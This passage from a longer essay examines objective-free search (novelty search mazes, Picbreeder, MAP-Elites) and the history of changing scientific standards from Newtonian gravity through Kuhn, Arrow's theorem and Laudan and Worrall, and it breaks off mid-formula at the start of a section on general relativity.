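Lehman and Stanley tested fitness-based search and novelty search on two mazes, running each method 40 times per maze. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but fitness-based search needed about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000.

In the hard maze, the search had to explore places that scored much worse before any robot could reach the goal. Within 250,000 trials, fitness-based search solved it in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. A control that gave robots random scores succeeded in 4 runs, so in this maze distance to the goal was no more useful for choosing parents than a random number.

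They then removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could drive out onto empty ground. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. In the enclosed maze, a robot could reach somewhere new only by learning to steer around the walls. Outside it, a robot could earn a high novelty score by stopping at a slightly different spot, without getting any better at avoiding walls.

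The description of behaviour also had a surprising effect. Recording a robot's position 200 times during a run did no significant harm, although it greatly enlarged the number of possible behaviours. Most cruder descriptions did no significant harm either. Even when the program recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid a robot had stopped in, it solved the maze in about 117,000 trials on average. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal and rewarded new distances, the method succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

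Describing robots by grid square groups those that stopped near one another, whereas describing them by distance from the goal can group a robot in a dead end with one in a useful corridor on the other side of the maze. If a search that uses distance has already filled the dead end, it won't count a robot that reaches the corridor as new. Novelty search can therefore discard a stepping stone for the same reason as any other search, because its evaluation function gives the stepping stone the same score as a robot that leads nowhere.

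### The goal check stayed in the program

The program still tested whether each robot had stopped within five units of the goal, and ended the run when one had. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that they needed this check to know when to stop. Without it, the successful robot would have sat in the archive with nothing to mark it as the answer. They used the objective only to recognise a solution, not to guide the search. The maze is therefore a case where the score is misleading but everybody knows from the start what a solution is.

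People also chose what counted as different. They chose well in the maze, where the goal was a location and the program described robots by location. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a study of related methods, calls such a description "aligned" with the goal, since a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. It contrasts this with recording which of four directions the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run. That allows 4⁵, or 1,024, different behaviours, and a search could find all of them without reaching the exit.

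A designer who knows what success looks like can choose a description of candidates that is aligned with the goal, even if she leaves the goal out of the score. Someone looking for a discovery whose value depends on an unstated standard can choose a description that separates the discovery from everything else only by luck, and she has no way to check whether she has.

### Breeding pictures without a shared goal

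Picbreeder came closer to a search with no goal. It was a website from Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida, where the public bred pictures the way people breed dogs. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe how a small network drew each picture. The network took a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returned a brightness and a colour. It combined simple functions, such as repeating sine waves and symmetrical bell curves.

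A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more that she liked, and NEAT then produced 15 variants of her choices. She could publish a picture when she was satisfied with it, and anyone else could then breed from it. The site opened in August 2007. Three years later it held more than 7,500 published pictures, the result of over 155,000 selections, and 88 per cent of them descended from another published picture.

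Picbreeder as a whole had no target, but Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) note in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* that users may form goals during a session, and that long lineages pass through many users with different motives. The site may be better described as having hundreds of short-lived standards than as having none.

The best-known picture is a skull. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces its ancestry through 74 generations, which include forms that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, none of which suggests a skull. People kept the dish because something about it appealed to them, and its structure later became part of a face.

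Visitors could also rate pictures, and the ratings suggest what a search guided by popularity would have lost. Secretan and colleagues counted 763 pictures as top-rated, with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. A top-rated picture had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. Since a published picture has at most one published parent, about 280 of the 763 must have had a top-rated parent, and the other 480 or so did not. If the site had kept only its top-rated pictures, it would have lost the parents of most of its later successes.

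Publicity may explain even the advantage of top-rated parents. The front page displayed top-rated pictures, and about four times as many users bred from them as from the average picture (1.09 users against 0.27), which is about the same ratio as 0.37 to 0.09. Secretan and colleagues concluded that a site should promote promising pictures but keep all of them.

### Six pictures as fixed targets

Woolley and Stanley then tested whether the software could reproduce six pictures when given them as targets. Five, which had first appeared by accident, came from the site's users or its lineages, and the sixth, "Simple", was a random first-generation image. They used the same type of network and the same breeding algorithm, but replaced the human user with a program. It scored each candidate by how closely its brightness matched the target at every pixel, and how closely the changes between neighbouring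 pixels matched. Each target had 20 runs, each with a population of 150 pictures instead of 15 and a limit of 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations originally | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in original network | Connections in new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
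| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

Every attempt to reproduce the Skull failed, although each run generated about 4.5 million candidates. Users saw roughly 1,100 pictures along the line that originally led to it. When the program did match a target, its networks were much larger than the originals because it had added small pieces of structure to fix the picture part by part.

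Woolley and Stanley tested whether the score was a poor measure of resemblance by giving the program the correct structure for the Simple network and having it search only for the strengths of the five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter comparison would have penalised them more heavily.

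A more serious objection concerns the choice of targets. The Skull is one picture out of thousands, and it became famous after somebody bred it. Someone always wins a raffle with a one-pound ticket, but that doesn't mean a pound is enough to make a particular person win. Woolley and Stanley accept that re-evolving the Skull from scratch would be "virtually impossible" even for a person. They think people should judge Picbreeder by its steady output of interesting pictures, not by whether it can repeat one of them.

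That seems a fair way to judge Picbreeder, but it makes the comparison weaker evidence against using objectives. The program was bad at finding one particular picture, and nobody has shown that the public, who were good at finding pictures worth having, would have done any better at that task.

### Two identical skulls

Fourteen years later, another team reproduced the Skull by aiming at it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the method behind most modern neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. They rearranged the Skull's network into regular layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it on the finished picture. The result looked the same as the original. The method also worked with a standard type of layered network, but it failed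 on the irregular networks that NEAT had grown.

The fixed target alone does not explain the failures of 2011, because a different kind of search reached the same target without difficulty. This counts against any strong claim that setting something as an objective makes it unreachable.

Each neuron in these networks responds to every point of the picture, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the network from Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the end. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and the earlier layers are a disorderly patchwork. Kumar and colleagues then varied single connections. Some of these changes opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye in the Picbreeder network, but in the trained network they only smeared the picture.

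They call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one fact, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several separate pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it.

The two skulls get the same score under any measure that compares finished pictures. Their descendants would be very different, though, since one network produces new faces and the other produces smears. The difference would soon appear in the pictures if a program kept both networks and went on breeding from them, but a program that stopped as soon as it matched the target would have no basis for choosing between them.

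Picbreeder's users chose pictures, not the networks that generated them, yet Huizinga and colleagues found that the networks were more modular and more hierarchical than chance would predict. Networks with more of this organisation also tended to have more published descendants. A likely reason is that people give up on a picture if every variant of it is a mess. Over many sessions, their choices would then favour networks that still produce coherent pictures when altered, although no one was scoring that property. The site also kept the pictures' ancestry, so years later researchers could judge the pictures by a standard that no user had in mind.

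The evidence for this is still fairly narrow. Kumar and colleagues analysed three pictures in depth, and the two methods they compared differ in how they build a network as well as in whether they have a target. NEAT started with a handful of connections and added more, whereas gradient descent started with a complete network and random connection strengths. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent might produce tidier networks if it were used to search for novelty.

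### A model in place of the public

If Picbreeder was productive because its users shared no goal, a machine should be able to take their place. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) tried this in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They rebuilt the site and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that takes in both images and text, choose the pictures. In each session, the model started from a published picture or a random one, bred it for 20 generations by choosing from a grid of 15 pictures each time, and published a result with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the pictures. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated every version of the experiment six times.

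To measure the range of an archive, they placed its pictures in a mathematical space where similar images lie close together. They picked 100 widely spaced pictures and measured how large the circles around them had to be to include all the others. A larger radius means a wider range. They did the same with one-sentence captions, which they generated for each picture with another AI call.

| Who made the selections | Range of pictures | Range of captions |
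|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, ordinary settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Public | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With ordinary settings, the model's archives were hardly more varied than archives built by random choice. The model came close to the public on a different measure, of how well an archive covered 1,824 common objects, so its pictures were not meaningless. But it kept making similar pictures, including dozens of slightly different foxes and fishbones. When the team let the model see its previous ten steps, several runs filled up with the tops of drinks cans. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the team's 2026 project page, shows a leaderboard from one of these runs that consists entirely of can tops, each with the maximum rating of 5.

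Both archives contain a car, but the two cars have quite different ancestors. The public's car came from a face, by way of an eye and a frog. The model's began as a chrome bird and became a driver's seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament before it turned into a roadster. People were more willing to change their idea of what a picture was.

Earle and colleagues tried to supply the missing variety by giving the model up to 1,000 invented personalities. This raised the range of captions above the public's. But 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in those archives were dense patterns, mostly grey, that a person cannot interpret. The team suspects that these patterns act like the trick images that fool recognition software, and that the captioning model therefore describes them in many different ways. If so, part of the winning score comes from inconsistent captions rather than variety in the pictures.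 The researchers could see the problem by looking at the pictures, so the caption score is a known proxy that needs repair. They suggest captioning each picture several times and checking whether the captions agree.

The comparison has limits. A model with invented personalities is still one model, whereas many people built the human archive over years. More capable models might do better, although the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and developed stronger fixations. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to credit Picbreeder's range to the lack of a goal alone, since the model had no assigned goal either. The public seems to have added many different and changeable ideas about what was worth keeping.

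### Keeping the best of each kind

Pure novelty search does not distinguish a good robot from a bad one that is equally unusual. Quality-diversity search restores selection for quality without letting one kind of candidate take over. One such method, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and stores only the highest-scoring candidate in each. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the candidate there, and tests the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. A clumsy robot that hops on one leg therefore competes only with other robots that hop.

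*Quality Diversity* mentions a use of MAP-Elites that shows why solutions other than the best can be worth storing. Researchers collected different ways for one robot to walk. When the robot was damaged, it could adapt by drawing on this collection, which included gaits that an intact robot would have had no reason to use. The damage changed which gait was best, but the test stayed the same because the goal was still to walk.

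When nobody has stated the standard, the protection MAP-Elites gives depends on which features define its cells. In the earlier example of three theories, it would have kept the discarded theory C if its cells had been based on the number of phenomena explained, but the team had not thought of counting phenomena. Cells based on an unrelated feature, such as the number of equations, might have saved C by luck. The team would then have had C without knowing why it mattered, which is still much better than having deleted it.

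According to *Quality Diversity*, an earlier study found that defining cells by descriptions that have little to do with the goal often slowed the discovery of passable solutions. As a remedy, the paper investigates using two descriptions at once, one for the kind of variety people want and another that helps the search make progress.

People can also guide part of the search. Woolley (2012) alternated between human choice and novelty search in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*. A person picked the behaviours that looked interesting and could then have the program search for new ones descended from them. On the deceptive maze, this method found solutions significantly faster than novelty search alone, and with simpler networks. Presumably it helped that a person can see which corridors in a maze lead somewhere.

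### The thesis about ambitious objectives

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), apply the lesson of these experiments to science funding, education and much else. They argue that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". An ambitious goal lies many stepping stones away, and these seldom resemble the goal, so closeness to it is a bad guide to which ones to take. The first computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommend collecting whatever is new and interesting and seeing where it leads. The arts laboratory FoAM has published reading notes under the same title, with extracts that give the main steps of the argument.

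They limit the claim to ambitious objectives, and agree that setting a goal makes sense when it is only one stepping stone away. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because nobody can count the stepping stones in advance. The 2011 paper has a similar difficulty. It defines a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time, so such an algorithm does badly on deceptive problems by definition. Mazes that researchers designed to be deceptive don't show how many real problems are deceptive.

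Novelty search does not always outperform fitness-based search. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task* (Riley, 2015), a student's course report, fitness-based search clearly beat novelty search on a simple walking task. Its best walkers covered an average of 56 to 73 per cent of the possible distance, compared with 19 per cent for novelty search. This is weak evidence, since the listed settings give fitness-based search a population of 100 and novelty search only 10. Lehman and Stanley provide better evidence with their own maze without outer walls, where novelty search had almost no advantage. They do not present it as a cure-all, and recommend it for deceptive problems where the task itself restricts what candidates can do.

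The historical examples can also be read another way. Engineers developed the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, for radar, and it later became the main component of the microwave oven. The engineers were pursuing an objective, even though it wasn't an oven. Similarly, the first engine-builders weren't thinking of aeroplanes, but the Wright brothers were trying to build one and needed an engine. It may be true that hardly any prerequisite of a great invention was made for the sake of that invention. This would still be so in a world where everybody pursued objectives, provided that they pursued different ones and could use each other's results. Picbreeder, with its many users and their passing aims, looks more like that world than like one without objectives.

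Good evidence supports the modest version of the thesis, that resemblance to a distant goal is often a poor reason for keeping something and that a search is less likely to get stuck if it keeps a variety of candidates. The evidence does not support the stronger advice to have no objective at all. In the maze, recognising the solution still required the objective.

The discoveries in the book's stories were also easy to recognise. Percy Spencer discovered the microwave's use in cooking in 1946, when a magnetron melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. He had not been looking for a new way to heat food, but he already knew what heating food was. Likewise, nobody set out to breed the Skull, but the user who saw it on the screen already knew what a skull looks like.

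## Newtonian gravity and the changing standards of science

Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in the *Principia* in 1687. The best physicists in Europe could see that it accounted for the motions of the planets, but some of them thought it failed as an explanation, by a standard that most of them shared. Over the next hundred years, scientists largely gave up that standard while keeping the theory.

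### A force with nothing to carry it

The standard came from the mechanical philosophy, which held that one body can change another's motion only by touching it. René Descartes had accordingly explained the planets' motion by a whirlpool of invisible fluid that carries them around the sun. In Newton's theory, every piece of matter attracts every other, but the theory includes no contact that would produce this pull. The pull grows with both masses and weakens with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance from the sun, the pull on each unit of a planet's mass is a quarter as strong.

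The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens saw the merits of this immediately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he wrote in his notebook that Newton had brushed aside the Cartesian whirlpools and shown that gravitation towards the sun keeps the planets in their orbits. But Huygens still wanted a medium that produced the pull. He also had an empirical objection. If every particle attracts every other, the Earth should have a particular shape, and gravity should vary with latitude by a particular amount. Huygens calculated different values from his own theory and claimed to have evidence for them.

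The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* recounts a letter that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote to Newton in March 1693. Leibniz praised Newton's "astonishing discovery" that gravitational attraction could produce elliptical orbits, but insisted that a moving fluid must be the real cause. He accepted talk of the sun attracting the Earth only as a figure of speech. Newton replied that whirlpools would disturb the planets and comets, whose motions were too regular for that. He added that he would not object if somebody explained gravity by some fine matter that left those motions undisturbed.

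The dispute sharpened in 1713, when Roger Cotes, the editor of the second edition of the *Principia*, wrote that gravity was a basic property of matter, like size and solidity. Leibniz and his followers accused the Newtonians of bringing back "occult qualities", the hidden powers that medieval philosophers had used as explanations and that the mechanical philosophy was supposed to have abolished.

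Newton himself may have taken this objection seriously. In a 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, he called it a great absurdity that one body could act on another through empty space with nothing to convey the action. Some scholars think he was rejecting only the idea that gravity is essential to matter, and the letter's meaning is still disputed. In public, he proposed a lower standard. In a passage added to the second edition of the Principia, he admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity and declined to invent one. "It is enough", he wrote, that gravity exists, follows the laws he had given, and accounts for the motions of the heavenly bodies and the sea.

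### How the demand for contact weakened

In the first edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke wrote that "bodies operate by impulse and nothing else". In a later published exchange with a bishop, he said that he could still conceive of no other way, but that Newton's book had convinced him it was presumptuous to limit God's power by his own narrow conceptions. He promised to correct the passage. Locke still found attraction at a distance unintelligible, but he gave up the rule that an effect must be intelligible to be real.

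Astronomers had a more practical reason to hesitate, because the theory still had serious gaps. The Moon's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's calculation gave only about half the observed rate. Alexis Clairaut removed this discrepancy about two decades after Newton's death. Between the late 1730s and the early 1750s, he and others closed several more gaps and produced the first really successful description of the Moon's motion. Mathematicians then used the theory to explain why planets depart from simple ellipses, which ended the opposition. By the 1790s, researchers studying orbits and the shape of the Earth took the theory for granted.

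Newton's gravity was therefore never a missed discovery. It did badly by the standard of explaining forces through contact but very well by the much older standard of predicting positions in the sky, as Leibniz and Huygens both acknowledged. A program that rejected every theory without a contact mechanism before checking its predictions would have rejected the *Principia* in 1687. European scientists shared no such rule, so Clairaut could do his calculations while philosophers argued about whether attraction made sense.

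The theory's success also gave scientists a stricter standard of accuracy. Before the *Principia*, Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally good, and even Kepler's method could misplace a planet by a quarter of the Moon's width. Astronomers could learn very little from errors this small. In Newton's theory, a planet follows an exact ellipse if only the sun pulls on it, so any departure from the ellipse must come from some further force, which astronomers can look for. They came to treat every systematic discrepancy, however small, as information about the world. This standard would have been hard to justify without a theory they could use to interpret the discrepancies.

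The older demand did not disappear completely, and Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory does without instantaneous action at a distance.

### The rule against unobservable things

Newton defended his silence about the cause of gravity by saying that he did not "feign hypotheses". Many of his successors turned this into a general rule that scientists should infer laws from observations and not explain things by entities that nobody can observe. The philosopher Larry Laudan used the fate of this rule as the second of two examples to argue that scientific standards change for good reasons.

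In the eighteenth century Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of tiny invisible particles that push bodies together. Leibniz had asked for a contact mechanism of this kind, which the old standard required, but under the new standard critics complained that it was only a hypothesis about things nobody could see.

The wave theory of light had the same defect, since the waves were supposed to travel through an unobservable medium, the ether. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a version of the theory for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, favoured the rival view that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

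Over the next two decades most physicists came to accept the wave theory. The leading writers on scientific method, including John Herschel and William Whewell, defended hypotheses about unobservable things if the hypotheses led to successful new predictions. Whewell particularly valued cases where a theory explains facts of a different kind from those it was designed for, which he called the "consilience of inductions". This is close to the measure that would have saved theory C in the example of the three theories.

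Scientists changed a rule because it excluded a theory they wanted to keep. Whether that was justified depends on why the bright spot should count so strongly in the theory's favour. Philosophers call a prediction "use novel" if the theorist did not use the predicted fact when constructing the theory. Champion explains in *Strong Novelty Regained* that this improves on asking only whether the fact was new, because a theory can also gain support from old facts that it was not designed to fit. It is difficult to find out what a theorist used, so one version of the definition requires only that the theorist did not know the fact. Fresnel's prediction meets both versions, since he neither used the spot nor knew about it.

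The standard was also less new than Laudan's example may suggest. In the preface to his *Treatise on Light* (1690), Huygens wrote that a hypothesis gains especially strong support when it predicts new phenomena and experiments confirm them. He had therefore stated the test more than a century before Arago saw the spot and the wave theory passed it. The main change in the nineteenth century was how much weight scientists gave this test relative to the rule about unobservable things.

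### Kuhn's five values

Thomas Kuhn thought that most disagreements over theories are about how much each standard should count. In an essay of 1977, Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it fits together internally and with other accepted theories.
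- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond the facts it was first meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or new relationships among known ones.

Kuhn held that all scientists share these values but can reasonably disagree about how to apply them, because each value is imprecise and the values often conflict. His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and that of Copernicus. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time needed a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Whether simplicity favoured Copernicus depended on how people defined it. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the motions, while Ptolemy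 needed two.

Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that if Kepler or someone else hadn't found other reasons to prefer a sun-centred system, nobody would have made those improvements and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. A search that kept theories by accuracy alone could easily have dropped his system, but the failure would have come from a misleading score rather than a missing standard.

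An example with invented marks shows the effect of different weights. Suppose two astronomers agree on every mark out of ten for Newton's gravity and for the whirlpool theory. One gives accuracy and agreement with contact physics equal weight, while the other gives accuracy 70 per cent of the weight.

| Theory and date | Accuracy | Agreement with contact physics | Score, equal weights | Score, 70% on accuracy |
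|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, 1700 | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Whirlpools, 1700 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Newton, 1790 | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Whirlpools, 1790 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

In 1700 the astronomers agree about all the facts but choose different theories. Newton's theory wins only for someone who puts more than 7/11 (about 64 per cent) of the weight on accuracy. By 1790 better calculations and measurements have lowered that threshold to 7/15 (about 47 per cent), so the first astronomer now prefers Newton's theory without having changed any weights. Part of what looks like a change of standards in the eighteenth century could have been a change in the theories' marks.

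The accuracy of Newton's theory cannot fully explain why it was accepted. Leibniz required any theory of gravity to explain how bodies act on each other by contact, and a theory that failed this requirement could not make up for it by being accurate. Anyone who agreed with him had to stop treating contact as a requirement, as Locke did, before the evidence could persuade them.

*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* offers a simpler account: Newton's theory beat Cartesian physics on every virtue anyone can think of, so scientists could all choose it however they weighted those virtues. This is plausible for 1790 but less so for 1700, because one of the virtues is consistency, which includes agreement with accepted physics, and Descartes's whirlpools agreed with it better than Newton's theory did.

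*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to Kuhn's word "values" because it suggests that people choose their criteria freely, and that two people with opposite values can agree to disagree. The objection matters to anyone writing an evaluation function. If some ways of weighting the criteria are better than others at leading to true theories, the designer can get the weights wrong, whereas if the weights are a matter of taste, the designer can only record somebody's taste.

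### Arrow's theorem and the choice of theories

Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories, meaning that many algorithms are acceptable and there is no way to pick out the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the worse possibility that no algorithm is acceptable. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and looked for a rule that combines the rankings.

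Majority voting among criteria can fail to pick a best theory. Suppose three theories rank P, Q, R on accuracy, Q, R, P on simplicity, and R, P, Q on scope. P ranks above Q on two of the three criteria, Q ranks above R on two, and R ranks above P on two, so every theory loses to another by majority vote.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. Okasha adapts his four conditions for a reasonable rule as follows:

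1. The rule must give an overall ranking whatever order the criteria put the theories in.
2. If every criterion prefers one theory to another, the overall ranking must prefer it too.
3. The overall order of two theories must depend only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion may always get its way.

With three or more theories, no rule satisfies all four conditions. An empiricist might drop the last condition and choose by accuracy, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha replies that real data contain random error, so the theory that best fits the existing data often fits the errors too.

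He prefers the economist Amartya Sen's solution for voting, which is to give the rule more information than rankings. Bayesian statistics does this by multiplying a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable it makes the evidence). Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.9, while its rival has 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.09 and 0.06, so the first theory wins. If its likelihood were 0.5 instead, its product would be 0.05 and it would lose. Each criterion would still rank the two theories as before, so the rankings alone can't determine which theory wins.

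Another option is for scientists to grade each theory on a common scale of words such as "Good" and "Fair". Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, shows that infinitely many rules then satisfy conditions similar to Arrow's. He recommends comparing middle grades first. In his example, an astronomer of about 1600 gives Ptolemy two Goods and a Fair, and gives Copernicus a Very Good for simplicity, a Good for accuracy and a Bad for consistency. Both have a middle grade of Good, and Ptolemy wins the tie because his other grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

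In the main reply to Okasha, Morreau (2013) disputes the first condition. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* uses a toy model of science to argue that criteria cannot rank theories in just any order. A voter might have preferred a different candidate, but an equation with two adjustable constants could not have been less simple than one with three and still been the same equation. A rule for choosing theories need not handle rankings that could never occur, so Arrow's original proof does not apply.

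In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) largely accepts this but denies that it settles the matter, because mathematicians have derived results like Arrow's from much weaker assumptions. Morreau also grants that some of these results constrain the choice of theories in his toy model. John Weymark found that acceptable rules exist for two criteria without ties when one of them ranks the theories in a fixed order. However, a single criterion then decides the outcome for at least one pair among any three theories. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* reports a proof that acceptable rules exist under the restriction that Morreau described.

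Arrow's theorem therefore does not seem to make rational choice between theories impossible, but avoiding the theorem does not produce a unique rule. Okasha concludes that Sen's way of avoiding it leads back to Kuhn's view that there are many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them. A program that adds up marks for accuracy and simplicity avoids the theorem because its designer has already decided how much accuracy a unit of simplicity is worth. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists can often make such comparisons outside statistics, which would leave the designer's decision without much support.

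### Laudan's web and Worrall's fixed point

If scientists share values but not a way to combine them, they may have to argue about the standards themselves. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan tried to show that they can do this rationally. He opposed the view that scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to aims, but have nothing left to appeal to when their aims differ.

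Laudan replaced this hierarchy with a model in which theories, methods and aims can each correct the others. A discovery can change a method, as when doctors began comparing new drugs with placebos after learning that patients often improve because they expect to. Experience can discredit an aim by showing that nobody can achieve it, which is roughly what happened to the hope that science would produce infallible knowledge. Scientists can also notice that their declared aims conflict with the theories they accept. Laudan saw this conflict in the rule against positing unobservable things, which people kept professing for some time while their best theories contained many of them.

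*Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (Cíntora, 1999) says that Laudan's purpose was to justify change at all three levels and so avoid relativism, which here means the view that a standard is good only according to the people who hold it.

John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied in 1988 that Laudan had still ended up with relativism. If every principle can change, Leibniz's and Newton's followers can each judge Newtonian physics by their own principles, and each side will conclude that it is right. To call a change of principles progress, we need a principle that was valid both before and after it.

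Worrall thought that scientists' detailed methods change but a few general principles stay the same, such as the principle that scientists should test a theory against its plausible rivals. On his reading, doctors who used the dummy pill were applying this old principle to new knowledge. Once they knew about the effect of expectation, "the patient expected to get better" became a plausible rival to "the drug works", and they had to rule it out.

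Laudan answered the next year that Worrall had misunderstood the threat from relativism. A relativist claims that nobody can give good reasons for preferring one set of standards to another. An unchanging principle does not refute this, because it can be as arbitrary as a changing one. Laudan treated rules of method as advice of the form "if you want this, do that", which people can test against the history of science. People can judge progress by the aims they have now. Someone who wants reliable predictions can say that astronomy improved between 1690 and 1790, whatever Descartes or Leibniz wanted from it.

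This gives the word "progress" a clear meaning, but the same method would allow a follower of Leibniz to say that physics had declined because it had become less intelligible. Laudan could reply that perfect intelligibility had proved unattainable and that people should drop aims they cannot achieve. If that principle can't change, Worrall has his fixed principle, but if it can, the follower of Leibniz may reject it. Worrall's own principle, however, is too general to settle much by itself. Everyone in 1700 could have agreed to test theories against plausible rivals and still disagreed about whether whirlpools were plausible.

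The two cases give Worrall limited support on the historical question. Huygens, Leibniz and Locke all counted Newton's success with the planets in his favour, even though they found attraction unintelligible. Poisson, who disliked the wave theory, tested it by a prediction. If scientists had stopped giving any credit for correct predictions in either case, that would be strong evidence against a fixed principle of this kind, but they did not. However, the only evidence that the principle is permanent is that it survived these changes, which does not show that it will survive every future one.

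### What a permanent evaluation function would have to contain

If Worrall is right, a search could in principle recognise a theory like Newton's without ever changing its evaluation function. The function would have to contain the general principle and none of the temporary rules that scientists derive from it. This is hard because the temporary rules look permanent to the people who hold them. A designer in 1680, for example, would very likely have rewarded contact mechanisms.

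Such a function would also need information that changes. Applying Worrall's principle requires a current list of plausible rivals, and rewarding new predictions requires a record of what the theorist already knew. Novelty search keeps such information in an archive that the program updates automatically, but deciding which rivals are plausible is itself a scientific judgement.

If Laudan is right, a later theory may give scientists good reason to revise any evaluation function a designer chooses. A search that never revises its function will eventually reject things it ought to keep. To avoid this, the search would have to revise its standards in light of its results. It would then have no permanent standard for judging whether a revision was an improvement, and would have to rely on the standards it had not yet revised.

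Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, assumes without argument that the measure of a good theory is permanent. The paper models science as a search that takes small steps towards lower "explanatory cost", which combines a theory's failed predictions, how hard it is to compute with, and how far it obscures the structure of nature. In this model, science gets stuck because reaching a better theory may require passing through several worse ones. That describes the case of Copernicus quite well, but not the quarrel over gravity, in which the two sides disagreed about how to score a theory. Leibniz would have rated an attraction without a mechanism as very obscure, while Cotes would have given it a low score for obscurity.

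The same disagreement has come up over machine learning in biology. Champion discusses the philosopher Emanuele Ratti's argument that programs are unlikely to overturn biological theory in practice, because researchers use the existing theory to decide whether an unexpected output is reliable. Researchers in 1687 could have used contact physics in the same way. Champion replies that working with existing concepts need not prevent people from changing them. For example, seismologists can use labels that everyone already accepts to train a program to predict where aftershocks will occur, and the results may still change their understanding of how earthquakes cause aftershocks. Newton likewise began with planetary observations that the followers of Descartes accepted.

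## General relativity and the attempts to have AI rediscover it

When Albert Einstein first tried to replace Newton's theory of gravity, in 1907, physicists and astronomers had been testing it for more than two centuries and had found almost nothing wrong with it. One series of tests concerned a coincidence. In Newton's physics a body has two kinds of mass. Inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and gravitational mass sets how hard gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

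a = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g

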